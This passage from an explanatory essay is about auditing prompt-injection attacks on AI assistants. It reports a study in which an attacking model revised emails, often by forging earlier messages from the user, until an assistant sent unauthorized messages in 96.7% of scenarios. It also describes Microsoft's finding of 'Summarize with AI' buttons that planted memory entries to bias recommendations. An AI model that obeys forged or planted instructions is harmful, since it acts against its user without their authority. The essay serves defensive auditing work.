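When the attacking model could revise its emails, it made the assistant send an unauthorized message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It most often did this by forging an earlier message from the user. In one example, the assistant identified the original email as an injection but treated a revised version as the user's instruction.

The theorem concerns agents that must decide whether to act. Applying it to auditors is an inference, but the same algebra holds. If an honest case and an attack leave identical evidence, an auditor who reports an attack with probability q will falsely accuse the honest case with probability q and miss the attack with probability 1 − q. Unlike the agent in the theorem, an auditor can report that the evidence is inconclusive, which avoids a false accusation without clearing an attacker.

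More influence tests would not help, because the auditor would run the same model on the same saved context in both cases. Outside verification can help, because the theorem applies only while the evidence is identical in both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, a question to the user, or a check against external records. In the refund example, a call to the department head might be enough. For the reviews, the auditor could ask the trade sites for their account records or contact the customer who supposedly wrote them. An auditor can wait weeks for a reply, which an agent in the middle of a task usually can't.

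### What established the public cases

The Reddit comment in the glue-on-pizza case was meant as a joke, which ruled out an attack. For the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported, the evidence was instead the planted text itself, which its researchers found in the links behind the buttons. They came across the practice while studying prompt injection, according to the notes to Microsoft's podcast of February 2026, and did not work backward from a suspicious recommendation.

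The wording of such a link makes its purpose clear, the website it appears on points to who placed it, and the company it names is the beneficiary. An isolated mistake is also unlikely to explain so many cases. Microsoft found that the 31 companies came from 14 industries, according to the security company Aviatrix.

This evidence shows that companies tried to influence assistants, but not that they changed any particular recommendation. Suppose the auditor found such a button on supplier B's website. To connect it to the manager's case, the auditor would need a record that she had clicked it and a memory entry with matching text, saved around the time of the click and before the recommendation. The auditor would also need replays in which deleting the entry made the assistant less likely to recommend B.
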